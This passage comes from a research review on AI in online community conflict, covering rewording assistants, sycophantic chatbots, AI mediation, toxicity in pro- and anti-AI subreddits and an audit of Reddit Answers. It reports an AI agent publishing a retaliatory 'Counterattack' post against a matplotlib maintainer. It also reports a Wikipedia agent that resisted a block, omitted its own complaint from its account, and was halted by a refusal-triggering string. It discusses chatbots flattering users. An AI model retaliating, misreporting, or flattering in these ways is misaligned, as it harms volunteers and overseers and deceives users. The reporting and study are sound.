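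The people who used the assistant also became more respectful of opponents, but they didn't rate the conversation more highly, probably because the assistant taught them to listen and this benefited the other person. This could be a problem on a forum, where members would have to put up with interruptions for the sake of someone they are arguing with.

The gains are modest, and the largest estimates are the least certain. Only 44% of participants stayed for the full chat, and the estimates for longer chats assume that the AI didn't affect who stayed. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so their suggestions might work better, but the effect wouldn't necessarily last.

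### Help for one person or for the group

Argyle and colleagues' participants couldn't choose their partners, whereas members of a forum can leave a thread they dislike and join one where people agree with them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, gave their participants that choice. They recruited 711 Americans for 80 sessions of six to fifteen people. The people in each session discussed whichever of seven political topics divided them most evenly. They chatted in small groups for four three-minute rounds, and after each round they could stay, switch groups or start a new one.

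In some sessions nobody had AI, and in the others everyone received suggested messages from GPT-4o, updated whenever someone in the group posted. One version, individual assistance, was given only the user's position and was instructed to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)." The other, relational assistance, was also given the positions of the other group members. The researchers told it to recognize what other people had said, look for areas of agreement and sound cooperative, without abandoning the user's own view.

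The researchers scored segregation from −1 to 1, where a score close to 1 means people talk only with those who share their opinion and a score around 0 means they mix at random. Without AI, the score stayed level or rose slightly. With relational assistance, it fell by 0.135 on average over the four rounds, a clear difference. With individual assistance, it changed no more than without AI, but the groups' average opinions moved further apart.

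People didn't switch groups more often with relational assistance, and only 6.4% of all participants changed their position on the topic. The mixing therefore came mostly from which groups people left and joined. Without AI, the more people disagreed with their group, the less positive their messages became, but relational assistance largely prevented this. Groups that exchanged many positive messages then tended to become more mixed. This last link is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign groups a tone.

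A few heavy users of AI can change a conversation. About three-quarters of the people with relational assistance used its suggestions for fewer than half of their messages, and a quarter never used them. But those who relied on AI most also posted most, and people almost always sent the suggestions they chose without editing them. People with relational assistance were also slightly more positive in the messages they wrote themselves.

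In May 2026, the researchers ran more sessions in which participants had no AI but saw the same cooperative advice on screen throughout. The participants' messages became a little more positive, but segregation didn't fall. This suggests that people need help putting such advice into practice, though the evidence is weaker than the main comparison because these sessions ran at least nine months later, with newly recruited people.

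The main comparison also can't separate the effect of information from the effect of goals, because the two kinds of assistance differed in both. The instructions for individual assistance were also unusually combative. An ordinary writing tool might do less damage, though it would still serve the writer more than the readers, like the tools that drew more dislikes in Møller and colleagues' 680-person experiment.

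### Chatbots that take the user's side

People also talk to chatbots about their quarrels in private, where the other person can't correct the story. The danger is sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with or flatter its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

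The researchers chose only these posts, which set the readers' rate of siding with the author at zero, so the 51% measures disagreement with Reddit's readers. Those readers can be wrong, but the result held up when the researchers used other people's judgments. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read an AI reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the person's behavior either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

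After the live chat, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the imagined conflicts, willingness fell by 28% and 21%. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

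One possible reason is that the supportive replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply affected their judgment just as much. They also rated the flattering version's replies as better and were 13% more likely to want to use it again, so a company that follows its users' ratings could make the problem worse.

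The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore compare supportive chatbots with critical ones, and some of the gap may come from critical chatbots making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. More apology isn't always better. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live chats, and a person who had been treated badly might have been right not to apologize. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with the other person.

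Long-term chatbot use may matter more than a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Repeated conversations about personal problems with a flattering chatbot made talking to other people feel harder and less satisfying. The studies concern close relationships, where people have much stronger reasons to put up with disagreement than on a forum. Members who get used to a chatbot's constant approval might tire of ordinary forum arguments sooner, but that is a guess.

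A chatbot that agrees with people doesn't always make them harder to deal with. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot. One chatbot always opposed the person's views, another always supported them, and a third presented both sides. Each participant then discussed the issue with another person by text.

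People who prepared with the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner, the opposite of what the research on sycophancy might suggest. Those who prepared with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less. These results are tentative because there were fewer than 30 people per chatbot on average.

Both findings can be true. Song and colleagues' participants discussed a public issue, so they could be agreeable without having to admit that they had hurt anyone. The participants may also have adopted the chatbot's friendly manner. A person can be polite and still refuse to apologize, so a forum that measured only tone could miss the harm that Cheng and colleagues found.

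### What makes the difference

The table compares the designs. "Sees" means the information about the dispute that the AI had to work with.

| Setting | What the AI tried to do | What it saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired chats about guns | Make one person's messages more respectful | The conversation so far | The partner felt better understood |
| Group chats, relational help | Find common ground | Everyone's position | Groups became more mixed |
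| Group chats, individual help | Press the user's case | The user's position | Groups' opinions moved further apart |
| Private advice about a quarrel | Take the user's side | The user's account | The user was less willing to make amends |
| Preparation with a supportive chatbot | Agree with the user | The user's arguments | The user was more agreeable afterwards |

The AI's goal is the best-supported explanation for the different results. Cheng and colleagues used the same model for both of their live chatbots and changed only its instructions, so the instructions must have caused the difference. A forum could therefore get opposite results from the same product depending on how the company set it up. The last row shows that serving the user's side doesn't always cause trouble, at least when the user has nothing to apologize for.

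Seeing the whole exchange probably helps as well, but the evidence is weaker. Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot was given only one side of the story, yet the people who used it were more willing to apologize. It couldn't assess whether an apology was due, because people leave things out when they describe their own quarrels. An assistant inside a thread can read what both people wrote, but it has no access to their private messages or past dealings.

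The effect may also depend on whether the other person knows that AI is involved. In Argyle and colleagues' experiment, only the person with the assistant saw the tutorial and the suggestions, so the partner could take a considerate message as a sign of real effort. Someone who learned that software had supplied the kind words might discount them, and the argument could turn into one about AI. Similarly, Hohenstein and colleagues found that people thought less of partners they suspected of using smart replies. But none of these experiments compared people who were told that their opponent had AI help with people who weren't, so this remains a guess.

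### Should AI mediate disputes?

Most AI in moderation finds and removes bad comments. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025), in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, argue that this does not address the disagreement. They would rather have AI act as a mediator, a neutral third party that helps people reach a voluntary agreement. Mediation suits Wikipedia because editors who disagree about an article still have to produce one text. Earlier research they cite links the lack of mediation there to worse decisions and to editors leaving. The main reason to consider software is that human mediators need a lot of time.

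The most developed example is the Habermas Machine, which collects individual opinions on a political topic, then writes and revises a statement that the whole group might accept. According to Huq and colleagues' account of that work, groups that used it became less divided, while people who only read each other's opinions did not. But researchers put those groups together for the experiment, so they had no shared history to argue about.

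Cho and colleagues think AI mediators are most likely to fail where people share a past, as they do in an online community. A mediator has to know the subject of the dispute, the community's customs, and the people involved and their relationships. The researchers asked 14 Wikipedia editors to read a real dispute, summarize it and then review an AI summary of it. The editors looked for 13 kinds of information, including who was speaking, how good the sources were and which rules someone had broken. The AI summaries often left out the kinds specific to Wikipedia. The study tested only summaries, and the researchers have not yet built a full mediator.

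The same gap could cause trouble in other communities. Members of the UFO server described earlier use its "conflict-resolution" channel to trade insults, so an AI mediator that softened every message would defeat the channel's purpose.

Software can already run civil discussions between people who disagree, under the right conditions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that has hosted more than 30,000 participants. The platform manages who speaks in small video groups and privately encourages quiet people to contribute. In a Finnish trial the paper cites, people changed their opinions by similar amounts whether they met in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or on the platform without one.

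The platform's participants accept an invitation, get balanced briefing materials and then speak at a scheduled time, and the organizers don't ask them to reach agreement. A forum offers few of these conditions. Anyone can join a thread at any hour, even if they have read nothing and only want to annoy people. The platform's success is therefore better evidence for structured discussions than for AI that joins an open argument.

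Calm may also be the wrong goal. Huq and colleagues warn that assistance like theirs could oversimplify disagreements or favor one group's idea of civility. They add that less segregation isn't always good, since contact can expose people to harassment. The online groups of fat people that Payne and colleagues studied were useful partly because hostile outsiders weren't there. An assistant that brought such a group together with its critics would reduce measured segregation but take away something members valued. Mediation also assumes that both sides have something to concede, which is false when one person is simply abusing the other.

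Researchers have hardly tested these tools on live forums or with marginalized people in mind. The derailment data came from real discussions, but the experiments on rewording, group assistance and sycophancy took place on the researchers' own platforms or in surveys. Cheng and colleagues checked whether traits such as race and gender changed sycophancy's effect and found no clear sign that they did. However, only 119 of the 800 people in the live chats identified as Black and 53 as Asian, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The team also chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

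Some of the groups in Huq and colleagues' study discussed whether public schools should ban books and lessons on sexuality and gender. Gay and transgender participants in those groups may have received suggestions to find common ground with people who supported a ban. If they stayed in the conversation, that counts as a success on the segregation score, but the score doesn't measure whether they felt heard or were still hurt and only more polite about it.

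## How does AI itself become a cause of conflict?

People also fight about AI. Some subreddits exist only to oppose it, defend it or argue about it. Their members call low-quality generated content "AI slop", AI systems "clankers" and AI's promoters "AI bros". r/antiai opened in March 2025 and received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months. In early 2026, two AI agents also got into public disputes with volunteers who had rejected the agents' work.

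### How hostile are the forums devoted to the fight?

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares subreddits devoted to the conflict over AI with subreddits for general discussion of AI. The researchers read the name, description and 20 randomly chosen posts of each of 74 candidate subreddits. They classed a subreddit as "polarized" if its stated purpose was to support, oppose or debate AI or, when the description was unclear, if at least 11 of the 20 posts did so. This produced 15 anti-AI communities, four pro-AI ones and two mixed ones where both sides post. For comparison, they used the four general AI subreddits with the most posts, including r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI.

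The researchers collected 931,640 posts, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. They calculated the toxicity figures from about 335,600 of these, after discarding posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, and posts with almost no text. They didn't score comments or images.

The researchers used Perspective API's definition of toxicity, under which harsh criticism of an AI company doesn't count unless it is rude or insulting. Three of them labelled 766 posts by hand, and the team tested eight language models on the same posts. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, found 79% of the posts that the humans had marked as toxic, and the humans had also marked 73% of the posts it flagged. The researchers then used it to label the remaining posts and identify the main target of each toxic one.

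| Communities | Posts scored | Toxic | Main target of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support or use AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides, about equally |
| General AI | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Across all the polarized communities, 30.0% of posts were toxic, almost seven times the rate in the general ones. The gap remained when the researchers gave every subreddit equal weight (26.3% versus 4.4%), so it isn't due to one or two huge forums.

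The difference between the pro-AI and anti-AI rows is much less reliable. Subreddits on the same side varied so widely that chance could easily have produced it, and r/DefendingAIArt alone supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts. The pro-AI percentage is higher, but the larger anti-AI communities produced more toxic posts, roughly 5,600 against supporters of AI compared with roughly 3,450 against its opponents, so each side can cite a true figure that makes the other look worse.

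Anti-AI communities also differ in whom they attack. In the three largest communities, most toxic posts with a clear target attacked people who support AI, but in r/clankers 84.1% of such posts attacked AI systems. This definition of toxicity covers insults to AI systems as well as to the people who use them, though only the people can be hurt.

New AI products drew more people into the conflict without making it more toxic. In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o, and users shared many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts in the polarized communities rose by 141%, but their toxicity rate stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April.

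### What the choice of communities does to the comparison

A forum for arguing will probably be more hostile than one for discussing a product, whatever the subject. Zhang and colleagues didn't include forums built around other disputes, such as political ones, so their figures can't show that AI makes people angrier than other subjects do. The figures also can't show that joining such a forum makes people more hostile, because the people who join may already be angry.

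The general communities are also an unusually calm baseline, because people who dislike AI have little reason to spend time on r/ChatGPT, and those who once argued there can now go to r/antiai. The study has no data on communities where the two sides meet without seeking an argument, such as a drawing forum or a fan community that must decide whether to allow generated pictures.

The researchers could score only what moderators had left up, so a strictly moderated forum would look more peaceful than its members are. Cleaning also removed posts without text, which left about half of r/antiai's posts but fewer than a tenth of r/FuckAI's, probably because most of r/FuckAI's were pictures or links. If people mock each other mainly through images, the true rates could be quite different.

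### Turning moderation against the other side

Members of both camps have tried to use platform rules against each other. In r/DefendingAIArt, posts proposed reporting anti-AI users to Reddit's administrators and coordinating votes, although Reddit forbids vote manipulation. In anti-AI communities, people described reporting AI images as spam. Some described uploading AI videos elsewhere to trigger copyright detection, presumably so that the system would treat the original as a copy.

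Moderators have joined the conflict. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand while the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026, someone posting in a pro-AI subreddit asked why its moderators didn't use a bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. Such bans are based on where people have posted, so they can also exclude someone who went to the other side's forum to disagree.

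The evidence consists of only about ten posts, five from each side, plus the two about bans. It shows that people have thought of these tactics and that some have used them, but not how common they are. There are probably more cases, because Zhang and colleagues searched mainly for the names of known anti-AI tools and so missed most actions that don't involve one. Moderators still have reason to care, because someone has to spend time checking every false report.

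### What each side is angry about

Artists who oppose generative AI object that companies trained models on their pictures without asking. Anyone can now request an image in a living artist's style, and a client who does so no longer needs to hire the artist. Many opponents also object when people post generated pictures as their own work. Members of art forums give praise and advice because they assume that a person learned to make the drawing, so these posters get that attention under false pretenses. They also make members doubt artists who really did draw their pictures.

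Supporters of AI art see themselves as people who can finally make something. Some lack the money or time for training, and others have a disability that makes drawing difficult. Many reject the claim that they do no work, because they may spend hours adjusting a picture. Zhang and colleagues quote a post complaining that critics "have no idea how much manual control goes into these images." Supporters also resent being shamed. In r/DefendingAIArt, seven of the twelve posts that the researchers classed under harassment or pressure described abuse that members said they had received.

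Zhang and colleagues cite research on the artists' complaints but none on the supporters', so this account of the supporters relies more on inference. Both sides of the argument invoke disability. An anti-AI post in the study calls AI enthusiasts "disgusting ableists," perhaps because some disabled artists resent the suggestion that they need AI to make art.

A person could accept both sets of grievances, believing that companies should have asked before training on artists' work and that a hobbyist who makes a picture of a game character doesn't deserve abuse. The main disagreement is whether using a model makes a person partly responsible for how the company built it. Companies made the decisions about consent, yet the largest anti-AI subreddits mostly attack users. One likely reason is that users, unlike companies, will read an insult and answer it.

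The camps also disagree less on some practical questions than their insults suggest. Of fourteen posts in pro-AI communities that criticized software that alters pictures to make them harder for AI to learn from, six expressed doubt that it worked, but none objected in principle to artists using it. People who posted about practical measures against AI were less likely to post toxic content than other members of the same subreddit who posted about as often.

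### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. Volunteers maintain it on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer reviews. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to make a small part of the code faster. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate a computer by itself.

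The agent kept a public log. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first mechanically replaced a command in all 52 places it occurred, which broke the software's automated build almost at once. It then narrowed the change to three places and measured a 36% speedup. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request because the maintainers had reserved the task for human contributors.

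According to the log *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. In a step labeled "Counterattack," it published a long post accusing him of hypocrisy and insecurity, and linked to it from the closed request. The log also includes the lesson "Don't accept discrimination quietly" and a plan to document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights."

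The agent argued, correctly, that a faster program is faster whoever wrote it, but speed wasn't the only purpose of the task. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* explains that the project sets aside some easy problems to attract newcomers who may stay and help. An agent that solves one takes away a beginner's exercise, much as someone who pastes a chatbot's story into r/WritingPrompts misses the practice the forum exists to provide.

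### Did a person tell it to attack?

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by Shambaugh on The Shamblog, reconstructs the account's activity on GitHub. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. No one person could have typed for that long, but the operator could have sent a single instruction to retaliate that wouldn't show up in the record.

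The operator later came forward in an anonymous statement, which The Shamblog quotes. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often, and usually answered its questions with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond," but context suggests a "not" is missing.

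The agent's personality came from a text file that its operator also released. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The file didn't call for attacks on people, and its one firm rule was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information.

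Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. The speed of the research and the lack of further attacks support the first possibility. The agent also published an apology, which a troll would have been less likely to do. But nobody can verify the statement or the file, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

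Moltbook, a social site supposedly reserved for AI agents, is a more general reason for caution. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that much of the activity there clearly came from people, and Shambaugh cites an early estimate of 54%.

Even if the human operator's account is accurate, they made the attack possible by giving the agent a public blog, letting it publish without review and telling it to stop asking before it replied. A different decision on any one of these could have kept the post private.

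### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

On March 6, volunteers who check new Wikipedia articles flagged the work of an account called TomWikiAssist as AI-generated, and the account confirmed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, two weeks before Wikipedia's broader ban on AI text. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of the dispute.

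Days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and volunteered its operator's name. When an editor posted the refusal string again, the string no longer worked, and the agent posted a complaint. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, because an editor had called it a "clanker," and on harassment, because of the string. It couldn't file a formal complaint, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one for it. Administrators then took away its access to the talk page.

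The agent moved the dispute to its own blog and to Moltbook. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) described this as a complaint of discrimination against bots, and InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) repeated that version in June. The agent's main post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), is milder. In it, the agent calls the block "Fair" and doesn't use the word "discrimination," but objects to the refusal string and to the editors' questions about who ran the account. The post leaves out the agent's own complaint against an editor.

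A person seems to have been more involved here than in the matplotlib case. The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, is a technology executive who thought Wikipedia lacked some important articles. According to the agent's post, Jacobs set a general direction, and the agent chose the topics and published without review. But Gizmodo reports that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" writing about the episode. The editor the agent had accused also found signs in its code history that Jacobs had changed the code between the two uses of the refusal string. If he did, he restored the agent's ability to argue, and the blog posts are weak evidence that it would have kept going unprompted.

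### Why an agent can outlast a volunteer

Both disputes demanded much less of the agent than of the people involved. A person whose code a maintainer rejects can also write an angry essay, but it takes an evening, and the person may regret having signed it. The matplotlib agent researched and published its attack in about two hours, according to its own log, then went on submitting code to other projects. *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), the Wikipedia agent's blog, listed 42 posts by March 17, at least three of them about how Wikipedia's editors had treated the agent. The blog requires every post to wait at least a day, to prevent "reactive posting," but waiting is no burden to an agent.

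Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply, because he worried that strangers would believe the accusations. He then had to correct the press, because a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica had used AI that made up quotations from him. The site retracted the article. On Wikipedia, several volunteers questioned the agent and read its long answers, and one searched its code for an explanation.

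The risk to reputation is just as uneven. Shambaugh contributes under his real name, and a search for it could turn up the attack for years. An agent has no career or friendships to protect, and its operator can replace the account. A ban works on a person partly through embarrassment and loss of standing, which don't deter an agent. Shambaugh told an interviewer that to hold the anonymous operator responsible, someone would have to subpoena GitHub and then trace an email address (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*).

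This argument rests on two cases, and no one has measured the effect. Both cases became news because they were strange, and the press would not have covered quieter ones. Another suspected agent, which Wikipedia's editors reported on March 19, ignored warnings but simply stopped once they blocked it. Shambaugh also told Weiss that low-quality submissions had increased at least severalfold, but that most still came from people using AI tools, not from agents acting alone.

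The harm in these two cases was also limited. Administrators can block an account in a moment, and once they had also closed the agent's talk page to it, it could no longer argue on Wikipedia. Shambaugh didn't consider the attack libelous, and the affair left him more enthusiastic about volunteering. But he recognized early that he was probably dealing with software, so he never feared that an obsessive stranger might come after him. A volunteer who thought a person had written the post could reasonably have been frightened.

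Volunteer projects can try to prevent such arguments by restricting what AI agents may do. Matplotlib's guide forbids agents to open requests or comment, to "preserve limited core developer capacity." The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another Python library, bars agents from submitting code on their own and adds that developers who want to talk to a chatbot "can do so themselves." These rules are easiest to apply when an agent discloses that it is one, as both of these agents did.

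## Whose voices survive when AI summarizes a community?

Subreddits can ban AI agents, but not the AI features that Reddit builds into the site. The most prominent of these is Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024, which answers people's questions by summarizing what members have written across the site. Someone who has never visited a subreddit may therefore learn what its members think from an AI-written summary.

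### How Reddit Answers works

Reddit Answers is a form of generative search. It retrieves posts from anywhere on Reddit that seem relevant to the question, then selects some of the comments under those posts. A language model then writes one answer, divided into sections, with a list of the source posts and short quotations that link to the original comments.

In an ordinary thread, several people reply under their own usernames, often disagree, and leave readers to decide whom to believe, whereas most of the text in Reddit Answers comes from a single narrator.

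Reddit has steadily given its AI answers a bigger place on the site. In late 2025 it began merging Reddit Answers with its ordinary search. It told investors that more than 80 million people were searching the site each week, up from 60 million, though not all of them used the AI. The company wants people to finish their searches on Reddit as well as start them there, according to Search Engine Land's *Reddit says 80 million people now use its search weekly*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, thinks the site's AI search is especially good at questions whose answer is "multiple perspectives from lots of people," as quoted in EMARKETER's *Reddit bets its future on becoming the internet's answer engine*. In September 2026 Reddit started testing an Ask tab for AI answers, next to the tabs for posts and comments.

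### How researchers audited it

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is a large audit of whether those many perspectives reach the reader. It covers 20 subreddits where people ask for advice or support about money, health, law, work, technology and relationships. Ten of them, such as r/personalfinance and r/legaladvice, are large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers. The other ten, such as r/PersonalFinanceNZ and r/MentalHealthUK, are smaller, with a median of 210,000.

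The researchers collected a year of posts and took 500 from each subreddit. Reddit Answers accepts only short questions and rejected about three-quarters of the full posts, so they used a language model to condense each post into a single question, such as "How long are you fixing your mortgage rate right now?"

They submitted all 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart, which produced 30,000 answers. They then downloaded every thread that the answers listed as a source, a total of 14.68 million comments from 8,590 communities.

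Each question came from a real post, so the researchers knew of at least one relevant thread and could check whether Reddit Answers found it. They also had the full threads, so they could compare the comments it used with those it left out. They couldn't see inside the system, so their results show what kinds of posts and comments it tends to use, but not why.

### Answers mix communities

A typical answer combined posts from about seven communities, and most of the posts came from outside the subreddit where the question arose. The table shows the main retrieval results.

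| | Questions from large communities | Questions from small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved posts that came from the question's own community | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| Questions for which the system found the original post | 35.7% | 42.6% |
| Pairs of runs that used exactly the same sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with the same sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |

About two-thirds of the posts retrieved for small communities came from larger ones, and 61.8% of those retrieved for large communities came from smaller ones. The second figure is less surprising because few subreddits are bigger than r/personalfinance.

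Using other communities can help. Someone who asks one subreddit about a rash might learn more from a doctor on another. But people in different places can need different answers, and advice from Americans about fixing a mortgage rate could mislead a New Zealander.

The audit may exaggerate this problem because the researchers told the language model to remove details such as nationality, age and gender unless they were central to the question. A real user in Auckland might have typed "NZ," but the mortgage question doesn't mention New Zealand, so Reddit Answers had no information about where the person lived. Five of the ten small communities serve a single country, so some of the drift toward larger communities may come from the missing country names.

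Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the system retrieved posts from other communities because they matched the question better. For 589 questions, they scored how closely the original post and each retrieved post matched the question in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The original post averaged 0.79 and the best retrieved post 0.72. For 79.3% of the questions, no retrieved post was a closer match than the original. They conclude that better matches don't explain the movement between communities. But a language model had written each question from the original post, which gave that post an advantage. A less similar post may also have better replies.

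### Popular posts are easier to find

Goyal and colleagues found that, within the same community, the system was more likely to retrieve the original post if it had a higher score (upvotes minus downvotes). For large communities, the odds of retrieval (the chance that the post is retrieved divided by the chance that it isn't) rose by 24.1% each time the score was multiplied by about 2.72.

Going from a score of 10 to 100 is about 2.3 e-folds. Each e-fold multiplies the odds of being found by 1.241, so a post that scores 100 has about 1.6 times the odds of one that scores 10. If the lower-scoring post had a 36% chance of being found, the higher-scoring one would have a 47% chance. For small communities, the odds increased by 16.4% per e-fold, so the same tenfold difference in score gives about 1.4 times the odds.

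That is a moderate advantage, and votes may not be the cause. A clearly written question could both attract more votes and be easier for the system to match.

Posts that resembled many others were also harder to find. If a post stood out from the closest competing post by one standard deviation (a measure of how much posts typically vary), its odds of retrieval roughly doubled. This could matter in support groups, where many members describe much the same crisis. A search system can barely tell those posts apart, even though each one is important to its writer and the people who reply.

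### The same question, different sources

Reddit Answers doesn't always use the same posts to answer the same question. Goyal and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of posts that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one. The median overlap was 0.43 for questions from small communities and 0.60 for those from large ones. Two runs that each used ten posts would have an overlap of 0.43 if they shared six.

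Nearly all of the variation came from retrieval. When two runs on a large-community question used the same sources, the answers were almost identical 89.6% of the time. When the sources differed, the answers were almost identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. Repeated answers were still usually close in meaning, with a median similarity of 0.91 for large communities and 0.89 for small ones. So two people who ask the same question may get much the same advice, supported by quotations from different members. A moderator who wants to know how Reddit Answers portrays a subreddit would have to ask each question several times.

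The results can't show what happens to very small forums, because a subreddit with 210,000 subscribers is small only compared with the largest ones. A group with 300 members gives the system far fewer posts to choose from, so it might appear even less reliably, or it might stand out because nobody else discusses its subject.

### Which comments the system selects

The researchers compared comments the system selected with others in the same thread, so differences in topic or popularity between threads couldn't affect the result. A typical selected comment had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for a typical unselected comment. Selected comments were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others.

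Reddit usually shows popular comments near the top, so a person who skims a thread sees much the same selection as someone who reads an AI summary of it. The summary leaves out many of the thread's voices, but perhaps few that a skimmer would have seen. However, someone reading the thread can keep scrolling to find the rest.

About 92% of the comments the system selected replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. Members often correct each other in replies to other comments. If someone recommends a dangerous remedy and a reply says the remedy put someone in hospital, the system is much more likely to pick up the recommendation than the warning. It also almost never used comments that moderators had marked as official. Many of those are standard rule reminders, but some warn readers.

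Unpopular comments, those with a score of zero or less, made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of the selected ones. Some unpopular comments were surely rude or wrong, but others would have been honest accounts that most members didn't like, and a vote count doesn't distinguish between them.

Writing style also mattered. The table shows how the odds of a comment being selected changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each quality.

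| Quality of the comment | Change in the odds of selection |
|---|---|
| Formal language | +49% |
| Telling people what they should or must do | +7% |
| Warm, social language | −8% |
| Personal experience ("I," past tense, feelings) | −21% |

Formality made far more difference than directiveness. The preference for directive comments is too small to show that they dominate the answers, but it still conflicts with the customs of some groups, such as the opioid-recovery subreddits described earlier, which have a norm against directive advice.

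Like the system, Reddit's voters favored formal comments and gave lower scores to personal ones. The researchers estimate that scores and position in the thread account for 37% of the system's tendency to leave out personal experience. After they adjusted for both, the odds of the system using a comment about personal experience were still 14% lower.

Another possibility is that personal stories often don't answer the question. Goyal and colleagues didn't measure relevance directly, but when they repeated the analysis using only comments that replied directly to the post, the odds were 13% lower. They also calculated that unmeasured factors would have to be about six times as influential as the measured ones to explain away the result. Relevance is therefore unlikely to explain everything, although the calculation depends on assumptions about how the two kinds of factors are related.

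### What gets lost in the rewriting

For 1,000 of the questions, the researchers compared the wording of the answers with that of the comments the answers quoted. First-person words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the comments to 0.06% in the answers, and language about the past fell from 2.7% to 0.9%.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, and even desirable. An AI that wrote "I" would be claiming experience it doesn't have, as GPT-4 did in its replies to people in recovery. It matters more whether readers can still tell that a statement rests on one person's experience. "One member said the medicine took six weeks to work" and "The medicine takes six weeks to work" both lack first-person words, so a count of pronouns can't distinguish them, but only the first shows how little evidence there is. The count also presumably leaves out the comments quoted in the answers, since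 those are full of first-person words, so readers still see some testimony.

The answers didn't sound more certain than the comments. Hedging words were slightly more common in the answers (4.7%) than in the comments (4.0%), and words that express certainty were a little less common.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, also used little first person when the researchers gave them the same questions and required them to search the web. First-person words made up 0.3% and 0.9% of their answers, respectively. The models also rarely cited Reddit, which accounted for only 7 of their 4,170 citations. Both models are now old, and newer ones may use Reddit more. But someone who asked either of them for advice would probably have seen nothing from these communities, while Reddit Answers at least shows a filtered version of what members wrote.

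Some AI answers evidently attribute advice to a community that its members never gave. Goyal and colleagues broke the answers down into 2,000 separate claims and had two AI models check whether the source comments supported them. One model judged 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, and both judged the same 8.7% unsupported. The models disagreed too much to establish the true rate.

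### The heroin case

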